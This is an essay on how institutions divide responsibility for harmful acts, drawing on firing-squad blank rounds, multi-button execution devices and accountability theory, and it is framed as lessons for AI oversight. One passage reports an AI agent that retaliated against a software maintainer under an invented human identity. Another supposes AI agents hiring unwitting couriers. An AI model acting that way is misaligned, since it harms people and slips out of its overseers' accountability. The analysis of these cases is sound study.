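# Institutional designs that spread or concentrate responsibility, and their lessons for AI oversight

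## How responsibility is spread, assigned and traced

Organisations that do dangerous work usually divide it among several people, and have some choice about how. A prison can load one rifle in a firing squad with a blank, so that each shooter can hope the fatal bullet came from someone else. A city can require one licensed engineer to sign the drawings before a bridge is built. These choices affect how people feel about what they did, what an investigator can work out afterwards, and who is held liable. Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same choices, since data workers, engineers, safety reviewers, business customers and users all contribute to what a model produces.

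People use the word "responsibility" for several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists accountability, liability, blameworthiness, the duties of a role and causation among the notions that overlap with it.

### Three nurses and a wrong dose

A doctor prescribes 1.0 milligram of a drug. Nurse A copies the order into the chart and misses the decimal point. Nurse B fills a syringe with 10 milligrams. Nurse C injects it, and the patient dies.

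*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. All three nurses have it, and so does the doctor, who could have prevented the missed decimal point by writing a plain "1".

A person's *feeling of responsibility* may not match their part in causing an error. Nurse C, who held the syringe, may think about it for years, while Nurse A, who made the original slip, may have gone off shift and never heard what happened. Sharing responsibility can also weaken the feeling before anything goes wrong. Nurse B doesn't check the figure because A has already handled it and C will look at it again. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*.

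*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or a hospital inquiry. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read Bovens's account as specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable person can be someone who had no direct hand in the harm but was chosen for seniority, for the ability to explain, or for having money. On this ward, the head nurse might be held accountable despite having been at home asleep.

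*Liability* is exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to compensate. The hospital may have to pay the family even though it did not itself give the injection. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if no one has shown fault. Cooper and colleagues favour that rule for harms with many contributors, because otherwise the victims bear the cost, as if the harm were bad luck.

Accountability does not require punishment. The forum essay *Accountability sinks* retells the case of Robin Lee Wascher, an air traffic controller in Los Angeles. In 1991 she cleared a jet to land on a runway where a small plane was waiting, and thirty-five people died in the collision. Wascher told a supervisor which plane the jet had probably hit, and later testified to the federal accident investigators. Nobody punished or charged her. The essay argues that her candour was worth more than her dismissal would have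 been, since any of her colleagues could have made the same mistake with the same broken radar.

That leaves *authority*, the power to make a decision or change it. Nurse C, for example, can refuse to inject. Dan Davies, a former bank regulator, argues in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, quotes this as his "fundamental law of accountability". The law fits badly with choosing an accountable person for their seniority or money. The sleeping head nurse could not have changed the injection, but she could have changed the ward's checking procedure, and it seems fairer to make her answer for that.

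### Contributing without being pivotal

A person is *pivotal* if a different choice by that person would have changed the outcome, given what the others did. Suppose a committee of three votes on whether to approve a risky experiment, and two yes votes are enough. If all three vote yes, they all contribute to the approval, but none of them is pivotal, because the experiment would still have been approved two to one if any one member had voted no.

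If the original vote had been two to one, both yes voters would have been pivotal, because a voter in this committee is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree.

The result depends on the rule as well as on the number of people. If approval needs all three votes, then three yes votes make all three members pivotal, since each of them could have blocked it. If a single yes is enough, three yes votes again leave nobody pivotal. (A requirement of unanimity also has an odd side effect: even with a secret ballot, approval reveals how everyone voted.)

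Under the ordinary test of causation, a person's act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened *but for* that act. In the three-to-nothing vote, this test clears everybody. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, connects the problem to a familiar excuse: if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. But the others who would have done it can make the same excuse. If we accept it from one person, we have to accept it from all of them, and then nobody is responsible for something that several people plainly did.

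Thompson, a political theorist, therefore adopts a revised test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. Any two of the committee's three yes votes are sufficient to approve the experiment, so if one were removed, each of the other two would be necessary. This holds whichever vote is removed, so all three members are causally responsible, even though none of them could have stopped the experiment alone.

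### The problem of many hands

The committee is an easy case because the three contributions are equal and everyone can see them. In a government department or a large company, contributions are unequal and not everyone can see them. This makes it hard to hold any individual responsible for an outcome that many people produced, a difficulty usually called the *problem of many hands*, the name Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson proposed judging each person by whether their act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion. Thompson rejected the two standard answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole.

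Thompson largely rejects both excuses in the later work. An executive who did not foresee a particular subordinate's slip is still responsible if the executive should have known that slips of that kind were probable. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually had a choice between unpleasant options.

Even so, Thompson thinks that after an oil spill, the combined faults of everyone from the drilling crew to the regulators still fall short of the harm. The proposed remedy is for an organisation to appoint particular people in advance to watch over its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when it looks likely to fail. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame, however many hands produced the disaster itself. Thompson admits the irony that this creates more hands. It may also be hard to find suitable overseers, because they need both independence and inside knowledge,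 and the people with the most inside knowledge tend to be the least independent.

A thorough investigation doesn't solve the problem by itself. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson considers this omission a serious loss, because a report that skips over individual failures is a poor guide for future officials.

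In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that it is too hasty to conclude that many hands make individual responsibility so elusive. In another paper, they distinguish a *responsibility void*, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from *fragmented* responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The ward looks like a case of fragmentation, since Nurse A is responsible for the wrong number, and B and C for not questioning it. Investigators looking for a single culprit could easily mistake this for a void.

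### Barriers, gaps and sinks

Computers give people more ways to avoid accountability. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four *barriers to accountability* in computing, and Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since updated the list for machine learning.

- **Many hands.** Separate teams write separate modules, which depend on other companies' software and on hardware. This hides who caused the harm.
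- **Bugs.** People treat software errors as a kind of weather, inevitable and nobody's doing. This hides the fact that someone may have been at fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which has no intentions; Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. It hides the humans who could answer.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim strong property rights in their software and disclaim its harms in the licence terms. Here nothing need be hidden at all. The owner simply doesn't answer.

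Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies the same four barriers to accountability to a radiation therapy machine that injured patients in the 1980s. Machine learning makes some of them harder to challenge. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that the system is performing as promised, because it is expected to be wrong 6% of the time. If the patient's family won't accept that, the developers can call this miss a bug. But people chose to accept a 6% error rate, and they can be held accountable for that choice.

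Singhal (2026) adds in *The Conscience Fallacy* that training combines the work of many hands in one model. The people who wrote the data, ranked the outputs, drafted the guiding principles and set the test thresholds all shape the model's conduct, but when it fails, observers see only the model. This is the reverse of a *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

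In all of these cases somebody had enough control to be a candidate for blame. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody with that much control. Matthias holds that responsibility requires knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it accepts the consequences. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house during proper use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. This arrangement no longer works when a machine goes on learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted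 this, and the building's operator did not choose it. A *responsibility gap* is a harm of this sort, for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame.

The size of the gap depends on how specifically the maker must have foreseen the error. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error in a particular lift. Thompson's standard requires only that the maker knew errors of this kind were probable, and a maker of learning lifts does know that. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. So the gap seems real for the particular error but much narrower for the decision to put the machine into use.

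Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, defend a stronger claim, that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make it impossible for anyone to be accountable. Their test case is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision). One OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer after its proposed code was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. An operator did exist, though, and a rule requiring operators to register could provide a way to find them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again.

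Davies's *accountability sink* is a rule or structure that cuts the link between a decision and anyone who can be made to answer for it. It does not require sophisticated technology. In one of his cases, which the forum essay quotes at length, 440 ground squirrels arrived from Beijing without import papers at Schiphol airport near Amsterdam in April 1999. Staff could neither send the animals on to Athens nor return them, and a Dutch government department had ordered their destruction, so they put all 440 into an industrial shredder. The airline, KLM, said afterwards that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but had also made an "assessment mistake". Davies points out that the only safeguard was the hope that people who follow orders 99 times out of 100 would disobey on the hundredth.

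In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies says he set out to write a book about how terrible accountability sinks are, but changed his mind after about a year. A modern industrial society makes too many decisions for individuals to personally take and answer for each one, and people want some decisions to be consistent. For example, we want a judge to follow a written rule rather than a private opinion. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies therefore distinguishes between sinks that managers build to protect themselves and sinks that come with making decisions at scale. In his view, a sink is dangerous when the people affected can no longer get any message through to the system, as when the squirrels' owner had nobody to call. A litigant who loses under a bad rule, by contrast, can appeal.

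The patient on the ward could die in any of these ways. With many hands, three people each make a small mistake. In a responsibility gap, an infusion pump has learned a new dosing pattern that neither its maker nor the nurses could have predicted. With an accountability sink, a hospital table sets the dose at 10 milligrams for everybody, the nurses may not depart from it, and complaints go to an office that cannot change it. Nissenbaum's barriers apply after the death, when the family asks what happened and is told that the pump had a bug.

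### Four questions for any design

To compare arrangements as different as a firing squad and a software release, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Does the participant know what he or she did?
2. Does a record show it?
3. Is someone named in advance?
4. Can that person stop the act? (Where nobody is named, ask this about the participant.)

Thompson's two excuses, ignorance and compulsion, apply when a person did not know what was happening or could not stop it. A record provides *traceability*, the ability to establish afterwards who or what contributed to an outcome and who approved it. A *named owner* is a person identified in advance as answerable for a defined decision or activity.

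It is tempting to line designs up on a single scale from "spread" to "concentrated". A few simple cases show why that doesn't work.

| Arrangement | Participant knows? | Record? | Named in advance? | Can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded drug trial | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret majority vote, only the result announced | Yes | No | No | Not alone |
| Nurse working alone, no chart | Yes | No | No | Yes |
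| Head nurse answers for every dose, but reads the charts next morning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In a blinded trial, the nurse injects from a coded syringe without knowing whether it holds the drug or a placebo, which resembles the blank round in a firing squad. But the trial office keeps the key to the codes, and a named investigator can halt the whole study. Responsibility looks spread if one considers what the nurse knows, and concentrated if one considers who can find out what was injected or stop the trial.

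Each answer can also change while the others stay the same. If the syringes are labelled, the trial nurse knows what she is giving. Giving the solitary nurse a chart creates a record, and listing her on the rota as the person who answers for the night's doses makes her a named owner. Requiring the head nurse's approval before each injection gives the head nurse the power to stop it.

Being able to stop something may be of little use to a person who doesn't know its purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people through online job platforms to run errands in the physical world. A courier hired to carry a parcel across town can always turn the job down, and in that sense can stop whatever the parcel is for. But the courier has no reason to refuse if nobody has told them what the parcel is for.

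## Firing squads and the blank round

A firing squad may include one rifle loaded with a blank, a cartridge with powder but no bullet. A blank bangs and flashes like a live round but does the prisoner no harm at the usual distance. If the soldiers know that one rifle holds a blank but don't know which, each of them can hope to have fired it. Each soldier still knows what the shot is for, and the blank hides only whether their own rifle held a bullet. Gray (2026), in *How does the US Army carry out a firing Squad Execution?*, describes such procedures as "designed to limit individual responsibility for the fatal shot".

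American armies shot deserters in the Revolutionary War and the Civil War, partly to deter other soldiers. According to The Marshall Project's *Are Firing Squads the Future of Executions?*, the method mostly disappeared in the early twentieth century, when officials moved executions out of public view. It has since returned. South Carolina has used it three times since March 2025, Idaho made it the state's primary method from 1 July 2026, and on 5 December 2026 the US Army shot Nidal Hasan, a former major who had killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Some of these squads use no blank rounds, while Hasan's had nine.

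### The 1944 procedure

The US Army's wartime rules are in the War Department's *Procedure for Military Executions* (1944), a restricted pamphlet that soldiers could not show to the public or the press. Under these rules, one officer runs the execution from start to finish.

1. Soldiers load twelve rifles in front of the officer. At least one rifle and at most four get blanks.
2. The officer places the rifles in a rack at random.
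3. Twelve men and a sergeant arrive unarmed, take the rifles from the rack, and halt 15 paces from the place where the prisoner will stand.
4. A guard brings the prisoner while a band plays the "Dead March". The officer reads out the charge and the sentence. The sergeant ties the prisoner to a post and puts a hood over his head, and a medical officer places a four-inch white target over his heart.
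5. The officer raises an arm, and the men unlock their rifles. The arm comes down to horizontal, and they aim. The officer drops the arm and calls "fire", and all twelve fire together.
6. The medical officer examines the prisoner. If a finishing shot is needed, the sergeant fires it with a hand weapon, from one foot away.
7. Once the medical officer has pronounced death, the twelve men return their rifles to the rack, again at random. The band plays "a lively air" on the way home.

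The scheme depends on the men returning their rifles to random slots. If each man put his rifle back in its original slot, anyone who later checked the spent cartridges in the rifles could work out who had fired what.

The officer could still know which rifles hold blanks, having watched the loading and racked the rifles personally. No rule requires the officer to lose track of them. Afterwards, the officer must report the time, the place and any unusual circumstances to the Adjutant General, the Army's chief administrative officer, but need not report the number of blanks or who held which rifle. A historian with the complete file could therefore learn who commanded the squad but not which of the twelve had shot the prisoner.

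The War Department was strict about command. The officer designated to carry out the sentence "will be responsible for its execution", and may pass the duty to a subordinate only through an order that officially names the subordinate. The designated officer also has some power to halt the execution. If the prisoner shows signs of insanity, the officer may call a board to examine them, and a finding of insanity suspends the execution. The twelve members of the squad do not have this power, and the report does not name them.

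The War Department gave no reason for the blanks, and they look more like a firing-squad custom than a principle about killing, since its other procedures let one man kill knowingly. A sergeant normally fires the finishing shot alone and knows what he has done, although in exceptional circumstances the officer may get permission to use six extra men instead. At a hanging, a sergeant adjusts the noose and springs the trap on the officer's signal, in full view of everyone present. The Army could have built a gallows with two levers if it had believed that an executioner needs to be left in doubt.

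### What the odds allow a shooter to believe

If rifles are assigned at random, a shooter's probability of having fired a live round is the number of live rounds divided by the number of rifles. Under the 1944 rules, that probability ranges from 8 in 12 to 11 in 12. A soldier who thought one, two, three and four blanks equally likely would put it at 79%.

Utah uses five shooters, one of whom has a rifle loaded with blanks. According to Pflaum's *How Utah's execution by firing squad works* (2017), which draws on the state's technical manual, the shooters are certified peace officers. A team leader loads each rifle with two rounds and takes care that nobody in the squad sees which rifle gets the blanks. The second round is for a second volley if the prisoner survives the first. According to the state's description, quoted in the UC Davis School of Law's *The Executioner's Conscience*, the five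 officers fire anonymously through ports in a brick wall.

South Carolina uses three shooters, all of whom are supposed to have live ammunition. The Army used thirteen to execute Nidal Hasan. The U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026) lists four members with live rounds, nine with blanks, and an officer who commanded them. A Reuters reporter who watched the execution also reports nine blanks in AsiaOne's *The execution of Nidal Hasan* (2026).

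| Squad | Live rounds | Blanks | Chance that a given shooter fired a live round | Chance that a given shooter fired the fatal round, if only one was fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, 1944 rules | 8 to 11 | 1 to 4 | 67 to 92% | 8% |
| Utah | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| South Carolina | 3 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| Hasan execution, if assignment was random | 4 | 9 | 31% | 8% |

The figures in the last column depend only on the number of shooters. If exactly one bullet kills and every shooter is equally likely to have fired it, each shooter's chance is one in twelve in a squad of twelve, or one in five in a squad of five, whether the squad has four blanks or none. Twelve soldiers with live rounds can therefore each believe they did not fire the fatal shot as reasonably as they could if one of them had a blank. Yet allowing that belief is the usual explanation for the blank, and the Associated Press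 gives it for the single blank in the Army's twelve-person squad in 1945, in the Salina Post's *U.S. Army plans first firing squad execution since World War II* (2026). Firing together is enough to allow the belief, which is why some commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that shot civilians in occupied eastern Europe, ordered volleys.

The blank adds the possibility that a squad member did not shoot the prisoner at all. In 1945 the chance of this was about 8%, so a member could hope it was true but could hardly believe it. At Fort Hood it would have been 69%. A member of that squad who knew the numbers and had a randomly chosen rifle could go home thinking that they had probably shot nobody.

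Speaking of one fatal bullet is also a little artificial. If four bullets go through the heart and any one of them would have killed, none of the four shooters is pivotal, because the prisoner would have died even if one of them had not fired. A shooter with a live round therefore already has the excuse that the shot made no difference, whether or not another rifle held a blank. On the Hart and Honoré test that Thompson adopts, all four still caused the death.

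Using more blanks and fewer bullets can even weaken this excuse. In a squad of thirteen with a single live round, each member has only an 8% chance of having fired it, but whoever did killed the prisoner alone. The Army's four live rounds avoid this if the shooters hit the heart.

A soldier who aims at a man's heart and pulls the trigger, knowing that the rifle may well hold a bullet, makes the same choice whether the cartridge is live or blank. Only what the shot causes depends on chance. If people should answer mainly for what they choose to do, the blank does not excuse any of the soldiers.

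### Whether the shooter can tell

The blank can only preserve doubt if shooters can't tell after firing whether they had it, and recoil gives a reason to think that they often can. A rifle kicks because pushing a bullet and hot gas forwards also pushes the rifle back with equal momentum. The bullets that the Army used for Hasan weigh 110 grains, or about 7 grams. At 900 metres per second (a plausible speed for a round of this size), such a bullet adds about 6.3 kilogram-metres per second of momentum to the recoil against the shooter's shoulder. A blank expels only gas, so it should kick noticeably less.

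Utah's shooters are well placed to notice whether they fired the blank, because they have all recently felt the recoil of a live round in the same rifle. To join the squad, an officer must hit a target the size of the one that will be placed over the prisoner's heart, from at least 21 feet, using the same weapons as on the day of the execution. One miss disqualifies the officer.

The Utah manual mentions a possible partial remedy. Pflaum notes that it refers to blank rounds in one place and to "wax bullets" in another. A wax bullet has some weight, so it produces more recoil than a plain blank. This may be why Utah mentions it, although Pflaum reports no reason. But wax is less than a tenth as dense as lead, so a wax bullet of the same size and speed would supply less than a tenth of the recoil that a blank lacks. Nerves, noise and the kick of the gas might still keep the shooter from noticing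 the difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that shooters can correctly tell a live round from a blank nine times in ten. Out of 100 shots by Utah squad members, 80 are live and 20 are blank. The shooters will judge 72 of the live rounds and 2 of the blanks to be live. So a Utah officer who feels a full kick can be 97% sure of having fired a bullet, up from 80% beforehand. In Hasan's squad, with random assignment, a soldier who feels a full kick goes from 31% sure to 80%.

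This is a problem for the device, because the people who lose their doubt are mostly those it was supposed to protect, the ones who fired live rounds. The person with the blank, who hasn't shot anyone, feels a soft recoil and gets some relief.

Another difficulty is that the rifles at Fort Hood may have shown which soldiers had blanks. The M110 is a semi-automatic rifle, which uses the gas from each shot to eject the empty case and load the next round. A blank has no bullet to hold the pressure in the barrel, so it may not produce enough force to do this. Soldiers on exercises solve this by fitting an adaptor over the muzzle, which lets the weapon work properly and safely with blanks, according to a Kunsan Air Base photo caption. The adaptors are easy to see. Palmer, in *Blank Check*, describes a red one for the M16 rifle and a yellow one for the M4. The Army could not safely have put adaptors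 on the rifles with live rounds. If it put them on the other nine, the difference might have been visible, and if it used none, nine soldiers may have noticed that their rifles failed to reload. The Army may have found a way to hide this, but its statement gives no details.

### Whether the blank comforts anyone

Direct evidence is very thin. Finding out would require comparing shooters from squads with and without a blank, and no such comparison seems to have been published. The UC Davis School of Law post asks why Utah withholds this information from its officers but doesn't answer the question.

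Evidence suggests that executions harm the people who carry them out. The Marshall Project cites interviews by NPR's Chiara Eisner with more than two dozen people who had been involved in executions. Many reported insomnia, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Because the interviews covered executions in general, they show a need for some kind of protection but not whether a blank round provides it.

The blank might help shooters earlier than people usually suppose. The thought that a rifle may hold the blank could help someone who is deciding whether to join a squad or trying to hold the rifle steady. Recognising a live round by its kick afterwards would not undo that. This is a guess about psychology, and recruiting volunteers makes it harder to test, since volunteers may need less help. The U.S. Army used volunteers for Hasan, and Idaho is recruiting them too.

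### Three shooters and two wounds

South Carolina's firing squads do not use a blank round, yet a serious dispute arose there over what the members of a squad had actually done.

On 11 April 2025, three employees of the state's Department of Corrections shot Mikal Mahdi. A state-commissioned autopsy found two wounds in his chest instead of the expected three. Eisner reports two kinds of explanation for the difference in Michigan Public's *A firing squad tried to shoot a prisoner in the heart*.

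The first explanation comes from a doctor's comment on the autopsy, which says "it is believed that" two bullets went in through the same wound. But the two wounds were almost exactly the same size, and pathologists who reviewed the report doubted that two bullets had passed through one small hole. Carl Wigren, who reviewed the documents for NPR, called the odds "pretty minuscule".

The other possibility is that only two bullets hit Mahdi. David Weiss, one of his lawyers, asked whether one of the three shooters had not fired, had a jammed gun, or had missed. Weiss was in the witness room and neither heard nor saw a ricochet, which is weak evidence against a miss.

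The South Carolina Supreme Court approved firing squads in 2024 on the understanding that the pain would last only ten to fifteen seconds, unless every member of the squad missed the heart. According to the autopsy, no bullet hit Mahdi's heart directly. Jonathan Arden, a pathologist hired by Mahdi's lawyers, estimated that Mahdi was conscious and in excruciating pain for 30 to 60 seconds. An Associated Press reporter heard Mahdi groan about 45 seconds after the shots and saw him continue breathing for another 80 seconds. The lawyers told the court that this was the "massive botch" it had described. State officials dispute the lawyers' claim, according to AsiaOne.

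Better records might have settled the number of bullets. Five weeks earlier, the same state had shot Brad Sigmon and used the same company for the autopsy. Sigmon's file contained more than 20 photographs, including X-rays and pictures of his clothes, his organs and the bullet fragments, and clearly showed three wounds near the heart. In Mahdi's case, the lawyers received a single photograph of his torso. An X-ray could have helped to count the bullets. A simple note of how many spent cartridges came out of the three rifles would at least have shown whether all three had fired.

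A shooter whose rifle jams would almost certainly notice, so somebody probably knows whether one did. But a 2023 state "shield law" keeps the shooters' identities secret, as the Death Penalty Information Center (2025) explains, and the state relies on it to refuse specific information about the people involved. The participants may therefore know what they did, and the state knows who they are, but the prisoner's lawyers can find out neither.

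A blank would have made the dispute worse. If South Carolina had put a blank in one of the three rifles, two wounds would have been expected, and nobody would have had a reason to ask about the third shooter. The 1944 rules allow even more confusion. If a doctor finds eight wounds, the officer may have loaded four blanks and every live round hit, or the officer may have loaded one blank and three men missed, on purpose or otherwise. Only the number of blanks would distinguish these cases, and the officer did not have to record it. A rule requiring the officer to record that number, but not who held which rifle, would let an investigator detect a miss and still leave the twelve men in doubt about who had fired a blank.

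### The squad at Fort Hood

Two days before Hasan's execution, the Army had not told the public how many people were in the squad, where on the base they would fire, from what distance, with what weapons, or whether all of them would have live rounds. States usually follow strict procedures that are often public, and the Associated Press reported in the Salina Post that experts on death penalty law found this secrecy unusual, even as states have been hiding more. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had planned to livestream the execution but dropped the idea after a backlash.

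Robert Dunham, who directs the Death Penalty Policy Project, told the Associated Press that small details can matter when a court decides whether a method is unconstitutionally cruel. Austin Sarat, a professor of politics and law at Amherst College, considers an execution botched if it departs from its protocol, and said people outside cannot recognise a departure "if we don't even know what the plan was". The same problem applies to the War Department's restricted pamphlet, though its rules were at least written down, and an inspector could have compared them with the officer's report.

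After the execution, the U.S. Army published a fairly full list of the people who had authorised it, but identified the thirteen shooters only by number. President Donald Trump approved the sentence on 2 October. Adam Telle, the acting Secretary of the Army, directed the time, place and manner on 6 October. The commandant of the United States Disciplinary Barracks, the Army's military prison, read out the charges and gave the squad its order.

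The Army did not state that chance decided who got a live round, or that the soldiers didn't know which they had. Its wording could even suggest the opposite, since it counts "live firing squad members" and "blank firing squad members", as if these were assigned roles, while the 1944 rules refer to rifles. That may just be clumsy drafting, as the same paragraph gives every member a rifle "carrying" a frangible bullet (one designed to break up on impact), which can't be right for nine of them. The eyewitness account in AsiaOne describes rifles resting on a high table and an officer giving a spoken command, but doesn't include what the soldiers knew. So the 31% in the table holds only if the soldiers didn't know which round they had. If the Army told them, the true figures are 100% for four of them and zero for the other nine, and the blanks left nobody in doubt about whether they had fired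 a live round.

It is hard to see why the Army would want nine soldiers firing blanks in that case, except perhaps to hide from onlookers which four had killed him. That would be a different kind of protection, because the four would still know what they had done.

Film might now reveal which soldiers fired live rounds. Two days after the execution, Scripps News' *Military filmed Nidal Hasan's execution for potential social media release* (2026) relayed a CBS News report that soldiers had been told to record it from several angles. The 1944 rules also allowed filming, but only for official purposes. If the footage shows the rifles clearly, a careful viewer might see which ones kicked hardest and which ejected a cartridge case. That would defeat the blanks' purpose of keeping the soldiers in doubt. Army regulations also require an after-action report within 72 hours, but they don't require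 its publication, and they make an autopsy optional.

### Idaho's remote trigger

Idaho's prison leaders first explored a remotely operated system in place of a squad because they did not want to depend on volunteers from among their own corrections officers. According to East Idaho News' *Idaho will soon turn to firing squad executions* (2026), the plan did not work out, and the department had to devise a human squad. It set out to recruit six volunteers who had each held a police certification for at least three years and had not been disciplined over firearms or the use of force in the past year.

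A remote system would have spared people from aiming at the prisoner and feeling the rifle kick, but somebody would still have had to fire it. If one person did that by pressing one button, Idaho would have replaced a group of shooters who could each attribute the death to the others with an operator who had killed alone, much like the Army's sergeant at the gallows. To spread responsibility again, the designers would have needed more than one button, or some way of hiding which button worked.

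## Execution machines and divided execution teams

Fred Leuchter, an American manufacturer of execution equipment, built a lethal injection machine with two buttons. Two people press them at the same moment, and a circuit randomly picks which person controls the machine, without revealing the choice. In *Death by Lethal Injection* (1988), an extract from the manual for Missouri's version, Leuchter writes that the circuit "will not retain the chosen executioner in memory". Nobody can therefore record who was chosen, whereas an officer who loads a blank into a rifle could note which rifle it was.

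### How Leuchter's machine works

The buttons are in a control room, and the syringes are in a separate unit in the execution chamber. Above each syringe, a rod keeps a weighted piston from falling.

1. Staff fill the syringes, set the pistons in place and take out the safety pins.
2. On command, both executioners press their buttons, and the circuit gives control to one of them.
3. Four seconds later, an electromagnet pulls out the first rod. The piston drops and pushes sodium pentothal, an anaesthetic, into the prisoner's vein over about ten seconds.
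4. After a minute the machine injects pancuronium bromide, which paralyses the prisoner, and after another minute potassium chloride, which stops the heart.

A button has no recoil, so the operators can't tell by feel whose press worked. If the circuit really does ignore one button, the death depends on one operator's press and the other's contributes nothing, unlike in a firing squad whose bullets would each have killed. In that case one of the operators killed the prisoner, but nobody can find out which.

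This doubt shrinks as an operator takes part in more executions, though. An operator has a 50% chance of having been in control at any one execution, but the chance of never having been in control falls to 3% after five and 0.1% after ten. A prison could avoid this by finding new operators each time, but it would then be asking more people to take part in a killing.

The backup systems protect the operators less well. If the timer fails, the two executioners throw pairs of switches, and a key switch set beforehand determines whose switches count. If the electricity fails, they pull pairs of knobs, and only one knob in each pair has a cable attached. So whoever prepared the machine knows which executioner is in control, and anyone who looks at the cables before they come off can see it too. An executioner who pulls a loose knob may also feel that no cable is attached.

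Leuchter also tried to limit his own responsibility. His company "assumes no liability for the intended or actual use of this device". This is an unusually pure example of Nissenbaum's ownership without liability, since the intended use is to kill someone. Leuchter writes that the company does not recommend the doses and is only passing on the drug manufacturers' recommendations.

### Japan's three buttons

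Japan executes prisoners by hanging. At the Tokyo Detention House, three officers press three buttons at the same time, and one of the buttons opens the trapdoor under the prisoner. This is meant to make it unclear which officer is responsible, according to The Japan Times (2018). The Justice Ministry let journalists photograph the button room in August 2010. According to a photo caption in Kyodo News' *Japan's execution chamber* (2010), the authorities keep secret which button works to spare the officers psychological burden.

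Japan's secrecy is weaker than Leuchter's because it depends on not telling people which button works, whereas Leuchter's main circuit leaves nothing to disclose. According to Nippon.com's *The Pressure of Death Row*, officers inspect the equipment and carry out trial runs before an execution. If the same button works every time, anyone who presses the buttons one by one during a test will find out which it is.

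In the 1890s a single guard pulled a lever to open the trapdoor. Sakurai (2008), in *An Inquiry about the Position of "Executioner"*, a study of Japanese official documents, remarks that the extra switches are meant to relieve the officers but arguably just involve more of them. A guard who pulls the only lever is certain of having opened the trapdoor. When three officers press buttons, each has a one in three chance of having opened it. The total probability is the same, but it is spread over three people who each have to wonder whether they did it.

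Sakurai also found that the law no longer specifies who carries out executions. A 1909 rule stated that guards were to do so on the orders of their superiors, but the government removed that wording in 1991 and never replaced it. When a member of parliament asked about this in 1998, an official replied that the only legal basis was the general duty of civil servants to obey their superiors.

The law is much clearer about people further from the trapdoor. *なぜ、死刑執行は秘密なのか？* ("Why are executions secret?"), a lawyer's presentation to a Tokyo bar association (Emura, 2024), sets out the provisions. The Minister of Justice must order the execution, and the prison must carry it out within five days. An official from the prosecutor's office then writes a report, which that official, the prosecutor and the head of the prison (or a deputy) all sign. The officers appear only in a pay regulation, which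 grants ¥20,000 each to at most five staff per execution.

In *東京拘置所の視察に関する質問事項* (2018), a list of questions with the Tokyo Detention House's replies, Amnesty International Japan asked who appoints these officers and by what criteria. The detention house declined to answer, and also declined to describe any psychological care the officers receive afterwards.

### Florida's primary executioner

Florida does not try to hide from its executioner what he or she has done. Its lethal injection procedure of 18 February 2025 appears in Shakoor and Shepherd (2025), *Appendix to Appellant's Brief Under Death Warrant*, which defence lawyers filed for a condemned prisoner. The team warden selects two executioners and designates one as primary, who is "solely responsible" for administering the drugs. The primary executioner empties eight numbered syringes into the intravenous line by hand and passes each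 one to the secondary executioner. They stop after the third syringe and may continue only once the team warden has determined that the prisoner is unconscious.

The procedure also produces many records. A team member marks each step on a checklist, and the team warden signs it at the end to attest that everyone performed the steps properly. Two agents from the state's Department of Law Enforcement watch, one in the execution chamber and one in the executioners' room, and each writes a log entry at least every two minutes.

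But the primary executioner, though "solely responsible", has little power to prevent the death. The secondary executioner takes over if the primary becomes unable to continue "for any reason", so a refusal would probably cause only a short delay. The team warden has the final say on every aspect of the process, and asks the governor over an open telephone line whether there is any reason to stop. Florida therefore assigns the physical act to one person and authority over the execution to two others.

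If Leuchter's circuit ignores one button, an operator who refuses to press theirs has an even chance of stopping the machine, at least until someone else presses it. Florida's primary executioner can have no doubt about having killed the prisoner, but refusing might not stop the execution, because a replacement is standing in the same room.

| Person who acts | Knows what he or she did? | Record of who did it? | Named in advance? | Can stop it? |
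|---|---|---|---|---|
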